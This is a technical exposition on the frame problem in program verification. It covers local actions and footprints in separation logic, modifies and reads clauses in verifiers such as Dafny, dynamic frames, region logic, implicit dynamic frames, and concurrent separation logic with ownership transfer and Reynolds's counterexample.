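For heaps, • is the union of two heaps with no address in common, and u is the empty heap. States can also include variables that are split in the same way as memory cells, and the frame rule then no longer needs its proviso about variables. Other separation algebras attach a read or write permission to each cell.

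A command becomes a function f that takes a starting state to the set of its possible final states, or to "fault". A single condition now replaces safety monotonicity and the frame property:

    if s and t are separate, then  f(s • t)  ⊆  f(s) * {t}

The right-hand side contains every state formed by adding t to a possible outcome from s. Fault counts as larger than any set of outcomes, so if f(s) is a fault, the condition holds automatically. Otherwise, f(s • t) cannot be a fault, and each of its outcomes must contain t unchanged. Calcagno and colleagues call functions that meet this condition local actions.

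We can test some commands on two cells. Let s be cell 10 and t be cell 20, and let both hold 2.

| Command | Result on cell 10 alone | What locality allows on both cells | Result on both cells | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| write 0 to cell 10 | 10: 0 | 10: 0, 20: 2 | 10: 0, 20: 2 | yes |
| free cell 10 | empty | 20: 2 | 20: 2 | yes |
| allocate a cell | 10: 2, and a new cell anywhere except 10 | 10: 2, 20: 2, and a new cell anywhere except 10 and 20 | 10: 2, 20: 2, and a new cell anywhere except 10 and 20 | yes |
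| set all cells to 0 | 10: 0 | 10: 0, 20: 2 | 10: 0, 20: 0 | no |

A table with two cells can show that a command is not local, but it cannot prove that a command is local. Calcagno and colleagues show that the condition holds in all states for the first three commands. The last command breaks the frame rule. It satisfies {10 ↦ 2} C {10 ↦ 0}, but adding 20 ↦ 2 to both the precondition and the postcondition gives a false triple. Programmers cannot write this command in the languages that separation logic covers, and typically not in C or Java either. A C program can only zero cells whose addresses it has, one at a time or in a block.

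To show that a program is local, it is enough to check that its basic commands are local. If two commands are local, then so is any command formed by running one after the other, choosing between them, or repeating either any number of times. Conditionals and loops can be built from these operations.

### What counts as separate

The definition doesn't require states to resemble memory. Raza and Gardner use integers as states to show that the same function can be local under one notion of separation and non-local under another. States combine by addition in one version, with 0 as the empty state, and by multiplication in the other, with 1 as the empty state. The multiplicative version must exclude 0, because 0 × 3 = 0 × 5 violates the condition about remainders. The table starts from the state 3 and uses 4 as the frame.

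| States combine by | Command | Run on 3, then combine with 4 | Combine 3 and 4, then run | Local? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| addition | add 2 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 7 + 2 = 9 | yes |
| addition | multiply by 2 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 7 × 2 = 14 | no |
| multiplication | add 2 | 5 × 4 = 20 | 12 + 2 = 14 | no |
| multiplication | multiply by 2 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 12 × 2 = 24 | yes |

Whether a function is local therefore depends on how states split. When states combine by addition, for example, multiplying by 2 is not local because it also doubles the frame.

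Calcagno and colleagues give a less artificial example. In a Petri net, a kind of diagram for modelling concurrent processes, tokens move between places. Suppose each place can hold at most one token. Moves are local if a state records whether each place it covers is full or empty, but not if a state is just the set of full places. In that second representation, a move that takes a token from place a to place b can happen in the state {a} but not in {a, b}, because b is already full. Leaving b out of a state means that b is empty, and adding a frame can make that false.

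### What exactly is a footprint?

The footprint of a command is, informally, the part of the state that it needs or changes. An exact definition turned out to be harder. According to Raza and Gardner, O'Hearn first proposed the smallest states on which the program is safe. For a write to cell 10 this gives cell 10, as it should. Yang then found that the definition fails for programs that allocate a cell and free it again. Raza and Gardner's version of the example is

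    x := new()
    dispose(x)

The smallest heap on which this program is safe is the empty one, so the specification should be {emp} C {emp}. By the frame rule, a heap with cell 10 in use still has cell 10 afterwards, with the same content. But something else is true as well:

    {10 ↦ v}  x := new(); dispose(x)  {10 ↦ v ∧ x ≠ 10}

Because cell 10 was in use, the new cell had to be somewhere else. But x ≠ 10 does not follow from a triple about the empty heap, because x may end up as 10 when the program starts on an empty heap. Even a triple that lists every possible final value of x for the empty heap would not help.

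The program is still local, because the locality condition only sets an upper limit on the outcomes from a larger state. A command may have fewer outcomes, and here the extra cell rules out one value of x. Many ordinary programs have this form, since they build a list, use it, and free it.

Raza and Gardner base their definition on this upper limit. For a state s, each smaller part s′ restricts what the command may do on s. Taking all these restrictions together gives what they call the local limit:

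    limit(s)  =  the outcomes that lie in  f(s′) * {s − s′}  for every s′ smaller than s

    s is a footprint of f  when  f(s) is strictly smaller than limit(s)

Here s − s′ is what remains of s without s′. A footprint in this sense is a whole state, and one command can have many of them. They are the states on which the command's behaviour does not follow from its behaviour on smaller states. For the program that allocates and frees a cell, the outcomes differ only in the final value of x:

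| Heap at the start | What smaller heaps allow | What can happen | Footprint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | anything, including a fault | x is any address | yes |
| cell 10 | x is any address | x is any address except 10 | yes |
| cells 10 and 20 | x is any address except 10 and 20 | x is any address except 10 and 20 | no |

Every heap with one cell is a footprint, and no larger heap is. The definition describes what a specification has to mention, not what the program touches, so the heap containing only cell 10 is a footprint even though the program never reads or changes that cell. Raza and Gardner call a specification complete if every true triple about the command follows from it, and they prove that the footprints are exactly the states that every complete specification must cover.

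Whether the footprints are also enough for a complete specification depends on the separation algebra. If repeatedly removing non-empty pieces from a state must eventually end, the footprints are enough, and no complete specification covers less. Ordinary heaps meet this condition because they are finite. If pieces can keep getting smaller, a smallest complete specification may not exist. For example, when permissions can be divided indefinitely, any non-zero permission is enough to read a cell, so the read can always be specified with a smaller one.

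A command can have no footprints when two non-empty states can combine to give the empty state. Suppose the states are integers combined by addition, so that 1 and −1 combine to 0, the empty state. The command that adds 3 has no footprints, because its result on 7 follows from its result on 6, which follows from its result on 5, and so on without end. A specification must still mention some state, but any single state is enough. If we know that the command takes 5 to 8, locality gives its result on every integer n, because n is 5 combined with n − 5. There are therefore infinitely many smallest specifications, and no state appears in all of them.

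Raza and Gardner also show how to make O'Hearn's simpler definition work for memory. In the usual model, a heap with only cell 42 implicitly represents all other addresses as free, much like the set of full places in the Petri net. Freeing a cell then discards information. After a program frees cell 10, the remaining state doesn't rule out a frame containing cell 10, although such a frame could not have been there at the start.

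Their alternative model adds an explicit free set to the state, containing every free address in the whole memory. Allocating and freeing require this set, but reading and writing do not. The program now starts and ends with the same free set F, and x is a member of F. If the frame contains cell 42, then F cannot contain 42, so x ≠ 42 follows from the frame rule. In this model, the footprints of every program are the smallest states on which it is safe.

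The reason is that each basic command now satisfies the locality condition as an equation:

    f(s • t)  =  f(s) * {t}    whenever f(s) is not a fault

So a frame can neither add nor remove outcomes. The drawback is that a state has only one free set, which cannot be split. Two procedures that both allocate or free memory therefore never have separate footprints. For example, the two recursive calls in the tree deletion, which shared nothing in the usual model, would both need the free set.

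### What real machines add

Reynolds's model has infinitely many addresses, so allocation always succeeds. On a machine with room for only 100 cells, allocation succeeds when 99 are in use and fails when all 100 are. If running out of memory counts as a fault, safety monotonicity is false. If the allocation command returns nil instead, the frame property is false, because nil is a possible result on the full heap but not on a smaller one.

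One repair is to let allocation return nil on any heap. Allocation is then local again, since locality allows a larger heap to remove outcomes but not to add new ones. Programs then have to check for nil after every allocation, which careful C programmers do anyway, but a proof can no longer show that an allocation succeeds. Commands that report how much memory is in use have a similar problem. Such a command returns 1 when only cell 10 is in use and 2 when cells 10 and 20 are, so the frame affects the result.

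The usual models also have no clock. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and a procedure that uses many cells can push other data out of it. Those data keep their values, as the frame rule guarantees, but the next read of them takes longer. This does not affect proofs about values unless a program measures the time and stores it. The stored value can then depend on memory outside the program's footprint. A model could restore locality by letting the clock return any number, but it could not then be used to prove anything about time.

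Some separation logics treat time or space as a resource. A program must hold a credit for each unit of time or space it uses, and the star divides credits between parts of a program as it divides cells. *Fibered Separation Logic* (Li, Doenges and Azevedo de Amorim, 2026) gives a general method for adding such credits to an existing logic. In its example, the specification must hold for every possible frame, so if the time a read takes depended on the cache, the credits would have to cover the slowest case.

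### Proving that something can happen

An ordinary triple makes a claim about all runs of a program. To show that a bug is real, we must prove that some run reaches it, and locality is not enough to make the frame rule hold for claims of this kind. For example, starting from the empty heap, some run of x := alloc() ends with x = 42. If we frame in 42 ↦ –, no run can end this way, because address 42 is no longer free. Locality does not rule this out, because it allows a larger heap to remove outcomes.

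*Outcome Separation Logic* (Zilberstein et al., 2023) deals with this by requiring a triple to hold for every allocator, however it chooses among the free addresses. Some allocators never choose 42, so the original claim is no longer provable and the frame rule cannot be applied to it.

*Hyper Separation Logic* (Gospodinov, Müller and Dardinier, 2026) also covers properties that compare several runs, such as the property that two runs with the same public inputs but different secrets give the same public output. Its assertions are about sets of states, with one state for each run. Its version of the star splits the heap in every state of the set and keeps every state whose existence either side asserts.

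They also found a second obstacle, which involves errors. Freeing x on an empty heap causes an error, so one might try to prove that the program fails. If the frame supplies cell x, however, the program succeeds. Gospodinov and colleagues therefore label such runs "unknown" and reserve the label "error" for failures that would also happen on any larger heap, such as freeing the same cell twice. (In their model, a freed cell stays in the heap with a special mark.)

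Their frame rule adds a frame F to a triple about C under these conditions:

- F does not assert that any run exists. After C, such an assertion would imply that C finishes, and C might run forever.
- F is about normal states only. A run that has already ended in an error would not execute C at all.
- C assigns to no variable in F, as in the ordinary rule.
- F also respects a restriction on "scaffold" variables, which the logic uses as an aid in proofs about reading from the heap.

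Within these limits, a frame can express more than it can in ordinary separation logic. If all runs have the same value in cell y before a call to a procedure that does not need y, the frame rule shows that they still do afterwards. Gospodinov and colleagues use this to prove a security property of a program that makes two procedure calls and whose output depends on y.

### Making the frame rule true by definition

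Gospodinov and colleagues define a triple as true only if it stays true with every permitted frame added. Their frame rule follows almost automatically from this definition, rather than from the locality of commands, but they then have to prove that each of the other rules holds for arbitrary frames. To make this easier, they show that it is enough to check frames about one run at a time. For instance, "all runs agree on y" splits into the cases where y is 0 in all runs, 1 in all runs, and so on. They verified their results with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

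Specialists call this technique "baking in" the frame rule, and it was in use well before 2026. Li and colleagues study it with category theory, in a framework that covers many separation logics at once. Let wp(C, Q) be the weakest precondition that guarantees Q after C, under some definition for which the frame rule may fail. The repaired version is

    wp′(C, Q)  =  for every assertion F,   F −* wp(C, Q * F)

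So a state satisfies the new precondition if, whatever separate frame F we add, running C leads to Q with F still there. Li and colleagues prove that this repair makes the precondition stricter only as far as the frame rule requires.

Building the frame rule into the definition of a triple keeps the logic sound for every command, but it does not make non-local commands any easier to reason about. Li and colleagues consider a command "wipe" that empties the whole heap. The triple {emp} wipe {emp} is true if the definition leaves out frames but false if it includes them, because wipe would have to preserve a non-empty frame and doesn't. The same argument works for any postcondition, so no triple about wipe is true unless its precondition is impossible to satisfy, which leaves wipe with no useful specification.

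### Separation as statistical independence

In probabilistic separation logics, two parts of a program's state are separate if they are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one does not change the probabilities for the other. Let x and y hold the results of two coin tosses. Then "x is a fair coin * y is a fair coin" is true. If the program runs y := x, each variable on its own is still a fair coin, but the assertion is false, even though x and y are stored in different places. Under the frame rule, if a command needs only x, and y was independent of x before it ran, then y is independent of the result. Li and colleagues trace this approach to a logic that Gilles Barthe, Justin Hsu and Kevin Liao published in 2019. Some later versions define separation by the names of variables, and others by the random events themselves. Earlier logics of the second kind, which can handle continuous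 quantities, needed extra conditions in the definition of a weakest precondition to make the frame rule hold. Li and colleagues instead require that any new randomness a command uses be independent of what was known before it ran, and the frame rule follows.

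## How else can a specification say what a procedure leaves unchanged?

In separation logic, a precondition describes the memory that a procedure may use, and the frame rule guarantees that everything else stays unchanged. Many verifiers still use an older approach, in which the specification lists what a procedure may change. This list is usually called a modifies clause, and the verifier concludes that everything not on it keeps its value.

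Such a list replaces the frame axioms described earlier. As the tutorial for OpenJML, a verifier for Java, points out, it would not be practical to write them all anyway, partly because a method cannot see every variable that its callers can. With the line "assignable counter1", a method may change counter1 and no other existing variable. ("Assignable" is the traditional keyword for a modifies clause in Java specifications.)

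### One procedure in two styles

Dafny is a programming language with its own verifier, and its specifications include sets of what a piece of code may read and write. Take a list that keeps its numbers in the first n places of an array a. A Dafny method for appending a number could look like this:

    class List {
        var a: array<int>
        var n: int
        // constructor omitted

        method Append(v: int)
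            requires 0 <= n < a.Length
            modifies this, a
            ensures  a == old(a) && n == old(n) + 1
            ensures  a[..n] == old(a[..n]) + [v]
        {
            a[n] := v;
            n := n + 1;
        }

        function Last(): int
            requires 0 < n <= a.Length
            reads this, a
        {
            a[n - 1]
        }
    }

The "requires" and "ensures" lines are preconditions and postconditions, "this" is the list object itself, and a[..n] means the first n elements.

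When Dafny verifies the body of Append, it checks that every write goes to an object listed in the modifies clause or to a new one. When it verifies a call to Append, it assumes that all other objects stay the same. Microsoft Research's *Dafny Quick Reference* defines a method's frame as the union of the listed sets plus the objects that the body allocates. So "frame" here means what may change, which is the opposite of its meaning in separation logic.

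A function changes nothing but may appear in specifications. Its reads clause limits what its result can depend on. According to Técnico Lisboa's *Software Specification*, a text for students, such clauses cover only the heap, so local variables never appear in them.

Suppose a program has two lists, l and m, and calls l.Append(5). Append may write to l and l.a, and m.Last() may read m and m.a. If l ≠ m and l.a ≠ m.a, Append writes to nothing that m.Last() reads, so m.Last() gives the same result as before. The verifier can work this out from the two methods' clauses without looking at their bodies.

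In separation logic, let cells l and l + 1 hold the array's address a and the count n:

    {l ↦ a, n  *  a + n ↦ –}
    append(l, v)
    {l ↦ a, n + 1  *  a + n ↦ v}

This specification covers three cells, so the numbers already in the list are part of the frame. In Dafny an array is a single object, so the modifies clause permits changes anywhere in it, and the last postcondition has to rule out changes to the older numbers. The separation logic version doesn't need the condition n < a.Length, because its precondition already requires cell a + n to exist.

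| Information | Dafny | Separation logic |
|---|---|---|
| what the procedure may change | modifies clause | cells in the precondition |
| what a fact depends on | reads clause | cells in the assertion |
| what stays the same | everything outside the modifies clause | any R that the frame rule adds |
| two lists do not overlap | l ≠ m and l.a ≠ m.a | a star between them |

### Where plain names fall short

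The clauses above work because the list consists of one object and one array, and both have names. Memory reached through private variables is harder to cover. In an example from *Dynamic Frames* (Kassios, 2006), a module represents a set of integers S. Other code can refer to S in specifications but cannot see the private array L that holds the elements. The operation insert(x) puts x at the front of L. Its specification contains "modifies S", which also permits changes to anything that S depends on.

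Suppose another part of the program defines y as the first element of the array p points to. Nothing in the specifications connects y with S, so the verifier assumes that insert leaves y unchanged. But p may point to L. If it does, and L contains 7 and 3, then y is 7 before insert(5) and 5 after it. This is called abstract aliasing.

Listing L in the clause would be a poor remedy because other modules' proofs would then depend on how this one stores its elements. Anyone who replaced the array with a linked list would have to revise those proofs. A data group is a public name for some private fields, so the clause can include the fields without exposing them. However, it doesn't specify which objects' fields may change.

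What a procedure leaves unchanged can depend on what the program has done so far. In *Local Reasoning for Global Invariants, Part I*, Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg (2013) use a tree in which each node has a "size" field that stores the number of nodes in its subtree. Adding a child to a node changes the size of that node and of every node above it. If b, c and d start as single nodes, two calls have the following effects, where each node counts as one of its own ancestors.

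| Call | Ancestors of the node that gets a child | Sizes of b, c and d afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 1, 1, 1 |
| b.add(c) | b | 2, 1, 1 |
| c.add(d) | c and b | 3, 2, 1 |

The call c.add(d) changes b, although b does not appear in the call. If the call had come first, it would not have changed b. The modifies clause therefore has to describe a set whose members depend on the current state.

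Some methods avoid these problems by restricting which objects may refer to each other. Kassios argues that such restrictions rule out several useful ways of writing programs. Another option is to make the specifications more expressive instead of restricting the programs.

### Listing the causes of a change

Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995), in *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications*, borrowed an idea from artificial intelligence called explanation closure. Instead of listing what each procedure may change, one lists what could explain a change in each quantity. For the list above, one might write:

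    if the length of l changes during a call,
    then the call was l.Append(v) for some v, or l.Clear()

Any other call leaves the length unchanged. With one such statement per quantity, m quantities need m statements instead of the mn that McCarthy and Hayes expected. An implementation is then correct only if every change it makes has a listed explanation.

One drawback is that whoever adds a procedure has to extend the explanations for everything it changes. Hidden sharing also remains a problem. In the set example, the explanations for y would have to include insert, but the author of y may not know that the set module exists.

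### Dynamic frames

Kassios makes the set of affected memory cells a quantity that specifications can mention, like S. A dynamic frame f is an expression whose value, in any state, is a set of cells in use. Its definition can stay private. Specifications then use four kinds of statement about f:

    Ξf            every cell in f keeps its value
    Δf            every cell in use outside f keeps its value
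    Λf            f grows only by cells that were not in use before
    f frames v    if every cell in f keeps its value, so does v

Δf corresponds to a modifies clause and "f frames v" to a reads clause. If a procedure satisfies Δf, g frames y, and f and g share no cells, then the procedure leaves y unchanged. A proof can now rule out abstract aliasing. In the set example, the proof must show that the frames of S and y are disjoint, and it fails if p points to L.

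The sets must also remain disjoint for the argument to apply to later calls. Kassios therefore requires g to frame itself, meaning that the membership of g depends only on cells in g. Δf preserves those cells, so g has the same members after the call. Λf ensures that any cells f gains are new, so none of them is in g, and the two sets remain disjoint. The procedure's implementer does not need to know about g.

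Dafny uses this approach, with a field in each object for the set of objects that represent it. If the list from before becomes a linked list with hidden nodes, its specification looks like this:

    method Append(v: int)
        requires Valid()
        modifies repr
        ensures  Valid() && fresh(repr - old(repr))
        ensures  items == old(items) + [v]

Here repr contains the list object and its nodes, and items is the sequence of numbers. Both are ghost fields, which exist only for the proof and are left out of the executable. Valid() holds the private conditions, for example that repr contains every node. The "fresh" condition is Λ for repr. The body of Append must also add the new node to repr, and the verifier must prove that Valid() is true again at the end.

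In separation logic, let List α l mean that cell l holds the address of a linked list that contains α. The whole specification is then

    {List α l}  append(l, v)  {List α·v l}

The predicate describes both the contents and the cells, so there is no separate set to update. Kassios acknowledges that specifications with dynamic frames may become too verbose and recommends special notation for common cases.

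In return, dynamic frames can overlap. One of Kassios's examples has two iterators, objects that each mark a position in the same list. An iterator's position depends on its own two cells and on the list's cells. Moving one iterator forward changes only that iterator's cells, so the other's position stays the same. The frame rule would require a star between the assertions about the two positions, but both assertions need the list's cells. In 2006 Kassios found it unclear how the frame rule could handle this case. Separation logics that can split a cell into several read-only shares now offer a way.

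Kassios also specifies a procedure that attaches the nodes of one list to another without copying them. The receiving list's frame gains cells that were already in use, so Λ would be false. The specification instead lets the frame grow to include new cells and the other list's cells. One earlier method required every procedure to satisfy Λ, which ruled out this one. In separation logic, the precondition joins the two lists with a star, and the postcondition describes a single list.

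### Region logic

Banerjee and colleagues turned dynamic frames into a version of Hoare logic that works well with SMT solvers, programs that automatically check logical formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data. These solvers handle first-order logic well, in which "for all" and "there exists" range over individual objects, but have difficulty with recursive definitions such as the one for trees.

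A region is a finite set of references to objects. Together with a field name, it describes a set of memory locations. For example, ancestors(b)‘size means the size fields of all ancestors of b. In the tree example, the call b.add(c) may write to

    b.chldrn,  c.parent,  ancestors(b)‘size,  ancestors(b)‘desc

where chldrn is a data group for the private links to the children, and desc is a ghost field with the set of a node's descendants. The ancestors of b are the nodes whose desc field contains b.

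The frame rule of region logic uses the ordinary "and". If ε is the set of locations that C may write to, the rule is:

    from    {P} C {Q}  [ε]
    infer   {P ∧ R} C {Q ∧ R}  [ε]

    provided that, if P and R are true, R depends on nothing in ε

This is the rule of constancy with a side condition that also covers the heap. Suppose we want to show that d.size = 10 is still true after b.add(c). This formula depends on the variable d and the location d.size. The call doesn't write to any variables, and fields with different names never overlap. The only possible conflict is between d.size and ancestors(b)‘size, so we only need to prove that d is not an ancestor of b. Unlike in basic separation logic, C may read the locations that R depends on, as long as it doesn't write to them.

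State-dependent sets complicate proofs about commands in sequence. The method add contains a loop that moves up the tree and updates each size:

    p := p.parent;  p.size := p.size + x.size

The second command alone writes to p.size. But the first command changes p, so in terms of the starting state, the pair writes to the size of p's parent. This means one cannot simply combine the two commands' effects. Banerjee and colleagues first replace p.size with the larger set ancestors(self)‘size, where self is the node that receives the child. This is sound because, throughout the loop, p is an ancestor of self, and changing p does not alter the set. A tool can avoid this step by translating modifies clauses into ordinary postconditions.

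The main drawback of region logic is the extra annotation. In the tree example, add must update desc for every ancestor, and the proof needs an invariant stating that desc is accurate. In experiments, Banerjee and colleagues found that an SMT solver could handle quantified invariants about all the nodes without help, but that explicit hints about framing were valuable for recursively defined predicates and for predicates that hide their definitions behind procedures.

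### Implicit dynamic frames

In 2009 Smans, Jacobs and Piessens, in *Implicit Dynamic Frames*, removed the clauses and let the tool infer them from the precondition, as in separation logic. Their specifications contain access assertions. acc(o.f) means that the procedure has permission to read and write field f of object o. A cell that stores one number can have this method:

    void setX(int v)
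        requires acc(this.x)
        ensures  acc(this.x) ∧ this.x = v

The precondition passes the permission from the caller to the method, and the postcondition returns it. A method may access an existing location only if its precondition requires permission for that location, so the precondition limits what the method can change. Suppose a program creates a cell c1, sets c1.x to 5, creates a second cell c2 and calls c2.setX(10). Creating c2 requires no permission for existing locations, and the call requires permission only for c2.x, so c1.x is still 5.

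One can hide the field by putting acc(this.x) inside a predicate called valid(). The specification of setX then requires valid() without revealing to other code which fields the predicate covers.

Smans and colleagues also specify the cell with explicit dynamic frames, which requires two modifies clauses, three reads clauses, two postconditions about new memory, and a function that returns the footprint. The implicit version needs none of these. The tool checks at every field access that the method has permission, and callers can assume without further proof that everything else is unchanged.

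The tool translates programs and specifications into first-order formulas for the SMT solver Z3. A literal translation was too hard for automatic provers when specifications used predicates such as valid(), so Smans and colleagues compute the set of required locations directly from the text of the precondition. On a desktop computer of the time, verification took 0.1 seconds for the cell, 11 seconds for a program in which objects observe each other, and 43 seconds for a linked list. The longest run took 127 seconds, for a program on which they verified only the framing. They did not time the explicit style on the same programs, so it is unclear from these figures whether the implicit style reduces the solver's work.

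The original version also has trouble with shared data that a method only reads. It has no separate permission for reading, so moving an iterator requires permission for the whole list. The specification of the move therefore needs a special postcondition, "untouched", to guarantee that the list keeps its contents and that other iterators on it stay valid. In *Verification Condition Generation for Permission Logics with Abstract Predicates and Abstraction Functions*, Heule, Kassios and colleagues later found subtle interactions when a tool combines predicates such as valid() with functions that read the heap.

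### How implicit dynamic frames relate to separation logic

An access assertion resembles x ↦ – in separation logic, but assertions with implicit dynamic frames can also contain expressions that read the heap, such as x.f = 5. Parkinson and Summers (2012), in *The Relationship Between Separation Logic and Implicit Dynamic Frames*, worked out the connection exactly. They start from the equivalence

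    x.f ↦ v    is the same as    acc(x.f) * x.f = v

Parkinson and Summers evaluate assertions using the whole heap H and a table P of permissions for its locations, instead of a portion of the heap. The star divides P but not H, so x.f = v can refer to a location whose permission is on the other side of the star. They proved that an assertion of separation logic is true of H and P exactly when it is true, in the usual sense, of the portion of H for which P grants permission.

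Parkinson and Summers then compared what verifiers have to prove. Chalice, a tool that uses implicit dynamic frames to verify concurrent programs, treats a procedure call as two steps. It "exhales" the precondition, checking its facts and giving up its permissions, and then "inhales" the postcondition, gaining its permissions and assuming its facts. For an assertion B to hold afterwards, separation logic requires A * B before exhaling A, and A −* B before inhaling A. They proved that Chalice's formulas are equivalent to these, provided the inhaled assertion is self-framing, meaning it includes permission for every location it reads.

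Chalice checks an assertion from left to right, so the order matters. Inhaling acc(x.f) * x.f = 3 works as intended. In the reverse order, Chalice would first assume that x.f is 3 and then, on gaining permission for x.f, discard any information about its value. It therefore rejects x.f = 3 * acc(x.f).

The result lets a tool like Chalice verify programs with specifications in intuitionistic separation logic, as long as the specifications stay within a fragment that excludes the separating implication and uses "there exists" only to introduce a value that some field holds. Most tools already have similar limits.

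Translating in the other direction is harder. An obvious method is to replace acc(x.f) with x.f ↦ v and every other x.f with v. But consider

    acc(x.f) * x = y * y.f = 4

This assertion has permission for y.f only because x and y are the same object, and a purely textual translation would not account for this. Mostowski (2015) calls the two formalisms equivalent. That is accurate for what they can verify within the fragment, but Parkinson and Summers did not find a simple translation in both directions.

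### Choosing between the styles

Explicit sets are ordinary mathematical objects, so a first-order solver can form their unions and check whether they overlap without any support for separation logic. They also let a specification distinguish reading from writing, which helps when two structures share data that neither changes. They fit more naturally than a strict division of the heap for programs like the one with the iterators, or the tree whose nodes can all be referenced from outside.

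But someone has to write these sets and keep them up to date. Specifying that several lists are disjoint again takes a condition for every pair, although each condition is now about two sets instead of chains of links. In separation logic, the stars express this disjointness, and a predicate such as List α l determines its own footprint. This makes specifications considerably shorter for lists and trees without much sharing. However, separation logic tools need specialized methods for reasoning about the heap. Many of them step through the program with a list of assertions that describe the heap, and use an ordinary solver only for questions about values. Implicit dynamic frames combine the short specifications with first-order solvers, but require a check that each assertion is self-framing.

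All these styles are in current use:

| Verifier | What it verifies | How it handles framing |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | programs in its own language | modifies and reads clauses with dynamic frames |
| OpenJML | Java | assignable clauses |
| KeY | Java | assignable clauses with dynamic frames |
| Frama-C | C | "assigns" clauses |
| Viper | an intermediate language, with translators from Python, Go, Rust and others | implicit dynamic frames |
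| VeriFast | C, Java and Rust | separation logic |
| Iris | proofs that people write in the proof assistant Rocq | separation logic |

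## What does it mean to own memory, and what if memory really is shared?

The two recursive calls in the tree deletion have separate footprints, so a program could run them in parallel, as two threads. Threads share a heap, and one thread may change a cell between any two steps of another. In 2001, O'Hearn began work on concurrent separation logic, a version of separation logic for threads.

### Threads with separate memory

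Write C₁ ∥ C₂ for a command that runs C₁ and C₂ as two threads and waits for both to finish. The central rule of the logic is the concurrency rule:

    from    {P₁} C₁ {Q₁}   and   {P₂} C₂ {Q₂}
    infer   {P₁ * P₂}  C₁ ∥ C₂  {Q₁ * Q₂}

    provided that neither command assigns to a variable
    that the other command or its assertions mention

For the tree deletion, this gives

    {tree(i) * tree(j)}
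    deletetree(i) ∥ deletetree(j)
    {emp * emp}

and the frame rule adds the root, p ↦ i, j, to both sides. In the earlier example with one child at address 20 and another at 30, each call reads two cells and frees two. The computer can interleave these eight commands in 70 ways, and the proof covers all of them without mentioning any. If the subtrees shared a node, both threads might free it, but then the precondition would be false.

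The frame rule is a special case of the concurrency rule in which the second thread does nothing. Both rules rely on a command with a proven triple accessing only the memory that its precondition describes and any that it allocates. This also prevents data races, in which two threads access the same memory at the same time and at least one changes it.

Tony Hoare had published a similar rule in 1972, which used an ordinary "and" and checked the program's text to keep the threads apart. That check treats a whole array as one variable. Brookes and O'Hearn (2016) point out in *Concurrent Separation Logic* that it therefore rejects a parallel sort in which each thread sorts half of an array. Later methods could handle such programs, but the proofs had to describe possible interference between the threads and then rule it out. With the star, the two halves of the array are two separate pieces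 of heap. According to O'Hearn's review, Hoare's immediate reaction to the new rule was "We can prove parallel quicksort!"

### Passing a cell through a buffer

Most threads also need to communicate. In O'Hearn's standard example, one thread allocates a cell and puts its address into a buffer, and another thread takes the address out, uses the cell and frees it:

    x := cons(7)      ∥      get(y)
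    put(x)                   use(y)
                             dispose(y)

The buffer consists of a variable c for the address and a variable full, which is false at the start:

    put(x)  =  with buf when ¬full do  c := x; full := true
    get(y)  =  with buf when full do   y := c; full := false

The command "with buf when B do C" waits until it can take the lock buf while B is true. It then runs C and releases the lock. Only one thread can hold the lock at a time.

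To prove this program correct, we choose an invariant for the lock. It describes the memory that belongs to the lock whenever no thread holds it:

    I  =  (full ∧ c ↦ –)  ∨  (¬full ∧ emp)

So a full buffer owns the cell at address c, and an empty buffer owns no cells. A thread that takes the lock gains the memory that I describes, and it must make I true again before it releases the lock:

    from    {(P * I) ∧ B}  C  {Q * I}
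    infer   {P}  with buf when B do C  {Q}

The proof for put goes as follows.

    {(x ↦ – * I) ∧ ¬full}
    {x ↦ – ∧ ¬full}             // an empty buffer owns nothing
    c := x; full := true
    {c ↦ – ∧ full}              // c and x hold the same address
    {I}
    {emp * I}

The rule then gives {x ↦ –} put(x) {emp}. A similar proof gives {emp} get(y) {y ↦ –}. If the new cell is at address 37, its owner changes like this:

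| After | Thread 1 owns | The buffer owns | Thread 2 owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| x := cons(7) | cell 37 | nothing | nothing |
| put(x) | nothing | cell 37 | nothing |
| get(y) | nothing | nothing | cell 37 |
| dispose(y) | nothing | nothing | nothing |

After put(x), thread 1 satisfies emp, although cell 37 is still in use and x still holds 37. In a concurrent program, emp therefore means that the thread owns nothing, and x ↦ – means that it owns the cell at x. If thread 1 ran [x] := 5 after put(x), the proof would fail, because a write needs x ↦ –. It should fail, because thread 2 might be using or freeing the cell at that moment.

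The program only copies the number 37 from x to c to y, and nothing in the code transfers ownership. We could instead choose an invariant under which the buffer never owns any cells. Thread 1 would then keep the cell and have to free it, and thread 2 would receive a number that it must not use as an address. No choice of invariant allows both threads to free the cell. In *Separation and Information Hiding*, O'Hearn, Yang and Reynolds make the same point, that "Ownership is in the eye of the Asserter", with a queue whose code stays the same whether it passes on plain numbers, cells or whole linked lists.

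### Hiding a module's memory

Ownership transfer also occurs in programs with a single thread. O'Hearn and colleagues use a memory manager that keeps unused pairs of cells in a linked list starting at f. Its procedures have these specifications:

    {emp}        alloc  {x ↦ –, –}
    {x ↦ –, –}   free   {emp}

Neither specification includes the list. The manager's own code has to satisfy longer versions, which use the separating conjunction * to add list(f) to each precondition and postcondition. The hypothetical frame rule lets proofs about the rest of the program use the short versions. Without it, every procedure that allocates memory would need list(f) in its specification.

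The rule protects the list even from programs that still have its addresses. Suppose a program calls free on the pair at x and then writes to the pair's first cell. This write would not make the manager's invariant false, because the invariant doesn't restrict what that cell contains. The proof still fails, because the program gave up ownership of the pair when it called free. Similarly, a program must own cell 42 to run [42] := 7, so cell 42 cannot be in the manager's list.

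### Reynolds's counterexample

O'Hearn's first version of the rules allowed any assertion as an invariant, and Reynolds showed that this leads to a contradiction. Take a lock r with the invariant "true", which every heap satisfies. Let C be the command "with r do skip", which takes the lock, does nothing and releases it. We can then derive:

    1.  {x ↦ –}  C  {emp}              the lock keeps the cell
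    2.  {emp}    C  {emp}              there is no cell
    3.  {x ↦ –}  C  {x ↦ –}            frame rule, from line 2
    4.  {x ↦ –}  C  {emp ∧ x ↦ –}      from lines 1 and 3

Line 1 follows from the rule for locks because "x ↦ – * true" implies "emp * true", so the thread may leave its cell behind when it releases the lock, and the invariant will still be true. Line 4 uses the conjunction rule of Hoare logic, which joins two triples about the same command with "and". No heap is both empty and non-empty, so line 4 means that C never finishes, but C actually finishes at once.

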